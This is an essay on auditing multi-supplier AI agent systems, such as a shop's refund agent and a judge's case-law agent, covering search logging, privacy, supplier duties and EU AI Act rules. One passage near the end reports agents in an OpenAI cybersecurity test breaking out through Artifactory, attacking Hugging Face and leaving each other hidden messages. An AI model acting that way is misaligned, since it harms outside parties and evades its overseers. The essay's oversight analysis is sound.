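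Identifiers are useful only if the shop also keeps the old versions of its passages and indexes. The embeddings for 50,000 passages take up about 200 megabytes, so the shop could keep a daily copy. With embeddings of the same size, each copy of a 300-million-passage collection like Intercom's would take up 1.2 terabytes, so saving only the changes would make more sense.

Privacy is a harder problem because queries to a support agent can contain names, addresses and medical details. OpenTelemetry warns that the fields for queries and messages may hold sensitive information. An earlier version of its conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that captured prompts to let operators turn the capture off. Careful operators therefore often start by deleting the information that auditors most need, unless the law requires them to keep it.

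The shop can reduce this conflict by keeping complete traces for test questions, which contain no customer data, and only versions, identifiers and scores for customers' questions. It could also save the full text for a small random sample of customers' questions and delete it after a few weeks. These steps would not have fully solved Anthropic's problem in 2025, when engineers needed to read the specific conversations users had complained about. The shop could also ask users who report a bad answer for permission to share its trace.

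Recording a search takes little time, but checking it before the customer gets an answer takes more. In Paul and Nandy's test system, the checks on passages and answers added a median of 120 milliseconds per request. They suggest running these checks in the background for most requests and delaying only high-stakes answers until the checks finish.

Monitoring the whole computer adds much more overhead. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) combined an agent's own trace with independent observations of processes, files and network connections. This monitoring made three test workloads take 62% to 409% longer. That might be worthwhile for an agent that runs code, since its own trace may omit what the code did. A refund agent that only searches and calls a few fixed tools needs it less.

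### Is it enough to test outcomes?

Many developers would rather test only the product's final outcomes. Customers care whether they get the right refund, not which passage the reranker put third, and a fault that never affects an outcome does no harm. Agents also correct some mistakes by searching again, so an auditor who investigated every weak search would waste a lot of time. Outcome tests also cost less and still work when the shop replaces its reranker.

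These are good reasons to start with outcomes, but an outcome test covers only the situations it includes. Claude Code's end-to-end tests, for example, missed a bug that appeared after an hour of inactivity. A model can also get the right answer by luck. The shop's model might grant the refund even if the exception never reached it, because most shops refund defective goods. It would then get the next case wrong if the shop had an unusual rule, such as requiring a photograph of the fault.

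*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) found this kind of hidden weakness in 300 traces of agents that answer business questions. Switching from a fast configuration to a reasoning one raised the share of answers based on real data from 21% to 73% and cut early refusals from 73% to zero. But on the finance questions, even the reasoning configuration used the required source tables only half the time, which a grader who looked only at final answers could have missed.

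An auditor can still use outcomes to decide which traces to read, starting with complaints and failed test questions. But a customer who accepts a mistaken refusal doesn't complain, so the shop would also have to read a random sample of conversations that ended without a complaint, and compare each refusal with the rules themselves rather than with the passages that the search returned.

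## Who has the access and the duty to audit the whole system?

An auditor can replay a request only if someone has kept the old index, the old embedder and the router's settings. In many products, these belong to different companies. Suppose the online shop buys its language model, embedding service, vector database (which holds the index) and router from four suppliers, and its own program passes data between them. The table shows what each party would typically see and control.

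| Party | Sees | Can change | Does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The final context and the answer | The model and its servers | Passages that the search left out |
| Embedding supplier | The text of queries and passages | The embedder | Which passages the search returned |
| Database supplier | Embeddings, searches and results | Index links, settings and compression | Whether the results were useful |
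| Router supplier | The customer's message and the chosen model | Thresholds and the pool of models | The shop's documents |
| Shop | The conversation, its own rules and whatever the suppliers return | Documents, prompts and the choice of suppliers | Changes that suppliers make without notice |

The shop sees by far the most. It can save every call, and it can request 200 passages instead of 100 to see which ones fell just below the usual cutoff. But it can't restore an embedder that the supplier has retired.

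Faults that involve two suppliers are the hardest to trace. Suppose the database supplier starts compressing embeddings, and the exception for defective goods now fails to reach the model for 10% of refund questions, up from 5%. In the same week, the router supplier adjusts a threshold, and the small model's share of refund questions rises from 20% to 80%. When the exception is missing, the small model wrongly refuses the refund 90% of the time, while the large model does so only 20% of the time because it usually searches again.

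Before the changes, the shop wrongly refused 1.7% of these customers, or 0.05 × (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90%). Afterwards it wrongly refused 7.6%, or 0.10 × (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 90%). Compression alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the new threshold alone to 3.8%.

Neither supplier could have predicted the 7.6%, because the database supplier doesn't know which model reads its results and the router supplier doesn't know how often the search misses the exception. The shop can measure the total by checking refusals against its rules, but to find the cause it would have to run the same questions with each change reversed. It would need both suppliers' cooperation for that, so no party can do this part of the audit alone.

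Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, call the boundary of such an assessment relative, because a system that has passed can become a component of a larger system that needs its own assessment. For example, if the embedding and database suppliers tested their products together, the shop would still have to test the pair with its router and model.

### Where European law draws the boundary

A company may prefer a narrow definition of its AI system. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition system from up to three billion images, told regulators that its algorithm and its database of embeddings were separate components, and that the algorithm was neutral. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses the case to show how unclear definitions can blur responsibility. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mostly because their privacy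 laws differ.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs include a ranking of passages as well as a written answer. In the definition quoted by the European Commission, a general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. According to a recital (an explanatory note in the law) reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

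The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. The shop's agent as a whole is therefore probably one AI system. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is a company that uses one. A shop that builds its own agent is likely to be both.

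The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a refund agent is unlikely to be one. An agent that searches case law for a judge probably would be, because the Act lists the administration of justice as a high-risk use. That agent could use the same four suppliers and miss a precedent the same way the shop's agent misses the exception.

### What the Act requires of logs and suppliers

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after release and in use. The provider of the judge's agent could argue that logging queries and answers is enough. A critic could reply that a missed precedent is a risk nobody can spot without a record of what the search returned.

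The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a database. Those logs must include the time of use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the results. This is the closest the article comes to requiring a search log, and the logs need not include inputs that should have matched but didn't.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work. It mainly covers how people delegate to the system and oversee it, so an operator could fix the gaps it describes and still not record the search candidates.

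Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. All four suppliers of the judge's agent would seem to fall under this rule. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for these agreements, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

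The rule exempts suppliers who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page encourages these suppliers to publish documentation such as model cards. A developer who builds the whole search from open components could therefore have no supplier who owes any help. This matters less with open software, because the developer can keep old versions and inspect them, which a customer of a hosted service often can't. It is unclear whether an embedder counts as a general-purpose model, since it serves many products but only turns text into numbers.

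In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added fines for "providers and operators" who breach the rule on supplier agreements. The AI Act's list of operators, reproduced by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that only supplies a database doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so the fine may apply to a provider who fails to get an agreement but not to a supplier who refuses one.

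The Digital Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. As of December 2026, Articles 12 and 25 therefore do not yet apply. The table combines the Omnibus's dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | In force since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
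| Logs and supplier agreements for listed high-risk uses, such as justice | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. The amended article and its explanatory recital leave unclear whether a new embedder would count as such a change.

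A company that builds on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission if the model's provider breaks the rules for general-purpose models, as the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. For now, this is the company's only formal route, and it does not cover complaints about a database.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

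Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) coordinated the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents includes a principle of auditability, under which authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. It divides the work between three roles:

- The agent's developer builds the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including how retrieved information influenced decisions.
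- The deployer adapts the logging to its own use, protects it from tampering and monitors it.
- Where several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration layer (the program that coordinates them) keeps the records consistent across agents and companies.

A shop that builds its own agent has all three roles. If a shop instead bought a finished agent from a software company, that company would build the logging and probably run the orchestration. The principle gives no task to suppliers of embedders, databases or routers, and its list of what to record doesn't include passages the search left out.

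Under a separate principle, on identity, model developers should signal material changes to their models. If this also applied to databases and routers, the shop would have known about the new compression and the new threshold. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) goes further in one respect by including documented updates to an agent's memory and knowledge in auditability, which would cover changes to the shop's index.

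Bengio and colleagues also draw on guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, and NIST, the US standards agency. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for agent applications covers faults that spread between agents. One remedy it gives is to check every sensitive tool call against written rules. This could stop an unauthorised refund at the shop but not a mistaken refusal, because a refusal calls no tool. The companion report itself suggests validating what an agent has stored to deal with corrupted memory.

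NIST's risk management framework calls for minimum performance thresholds and an explicit decision on whether to deploy. The shop could set a minimum for how often its planted test rules must reach the model's context. In its work on agent hijacking, NIST adds that defences which work against known attacks can fail against new ones, as rerankers did once attackers had prepared for them.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the third commitment in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is that providers of models with systemic risk keep assessing and reducing those risks after release. A provider that does this seriously has to learn how its model behaves inside products that other companies built, but its own logs normally contain only the final context and the answer.

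None of these documents is legally binding on the shop. OWASP and NIST publish advice, which the shop must follow only if a contract or another law requires it. The Code of Practice has "limited legal effect", in the words of the European Union's amending law, but a model provider can rely on an approved code to show that it meets its duties under the Act.

### Should one company answer for the whole product?

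The best reason to hold the shop responsible is that only the shop can tell whether a refusal was wrong. It has the rules and the customer's message, it decides how many passages to fetch, and it can replace a supplier. If one company is responsible, the customer doesn't have to find out which of five caused the mistake. A shop that has to pay for its mistakes also has a reason to ask for evidence before signing a contract. The Act takes roughly this approach for high-risk systems by placing the main duties on the provider.

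Making a company responsible for the whole system does not give it the access it needs to audit that system. A large bank could make its database supplier keep old versions for a year, but a small shop usually has to accept standard terms. In the example with two changes, the shop would be responsible for the 7.6% but unable to trace it, so it wouldn't know which supplier to replace.

### Should suppliers have to provide access and evidence?

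Suppliers can see patterns that their customers can't. Suppose a database fault affects one search in 10,000. A shop that runs 1,000 searches a day would see it about once every ten days and probably dismiss it as chance. A supplier with 1,000 such customers would have about 100 cases a day. The supplier also knows when it changed something, and it can test a change once for all its customers. During Anthropic's routing error, users noticed worse answers but couldn't see which servers had produced them.

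However, a supplier's evidence covers only its component. The database supplier can show that its index finds 98% of the nearest embeddings, but not that these results include the exception for defective goods. Suppliers also have trade secrets to protect, and Bengio and colleagues report that commercial sensitivities can already hinder joint tests of agents from different companies.

Suppliers could be required to announce changes in advance, keep the previous version available for a few months, and return the router's scores and the type of server with each answer. These duties would cost them little and reveal few secrets. In the example, advance notice and access to the old versions would have been enough for the shop to test all four combinations itself. Such duties seem a better first demand than full access to a supplier's code, which a small shop could hardly use.

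### Do outside auditors need a right to inspect?

Companies under investigation may not find, or may not publish, everything that matters. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had broken out through Artifactory, a service for installing software packages, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lu and Bengio recount that later investigations by OpenAI and the evaluator METR found that the incident had started earlier and involved many more agents than OpenAI first reported. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May in Artifactory, which no test of the model alone would have covered. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July because it had stopped working, and the rebuild erased the original messages.

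Outside investigators helped correct the account in that case, but OpenAI took part in the investigation. A right of inspection matters most when a company does not want to cooperate. Microsoft left questions about the Copilot fault unanswered, and nobody outside the company could look for the answers.

The EU's AI Office now has such rights over some products. It can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to preserve data and explain its systems, and appoint independent auditors. It can also penalize a company that refuses, by up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of refusal. But these powers mainly cover products whose model and system come from the same company or group, along with very large online platforms and search engines. A product assembled from four unrelated suppliers normally falls to national authorities, which have their own inspection powers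 but may have to gather evidence from companies in several countries.

A right to inspect is of little use unless the provider also has to keep records. Inspection is expensive, exposes customers' conversations to more people and can easily miss a fault because of its timing. If an auditor tests the live product on one random day a year, a fault that lasts 30 days has about an 8% chance (30/365) of being active that day. An auditor with good traces from the whole year could find the fault whenever it occurred.

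For a refund agent, holding the shop responsible and giving its suppliers a few modest duties is probably enough, because a mistaken refusal costs one customer the price of some headphones. An agent that searches case law for a judge needs more oversight, because a missed precedent could decide a case and neither the judge nor the losing side would see anything wrong with the agent's summary. The argument for outside inspection is strongest here. The AI Office's power over products from a single company excludes systems for the administration of justice, so national authorities will have to inspect them. The logging rules they would rely on do not apply until December 2027.
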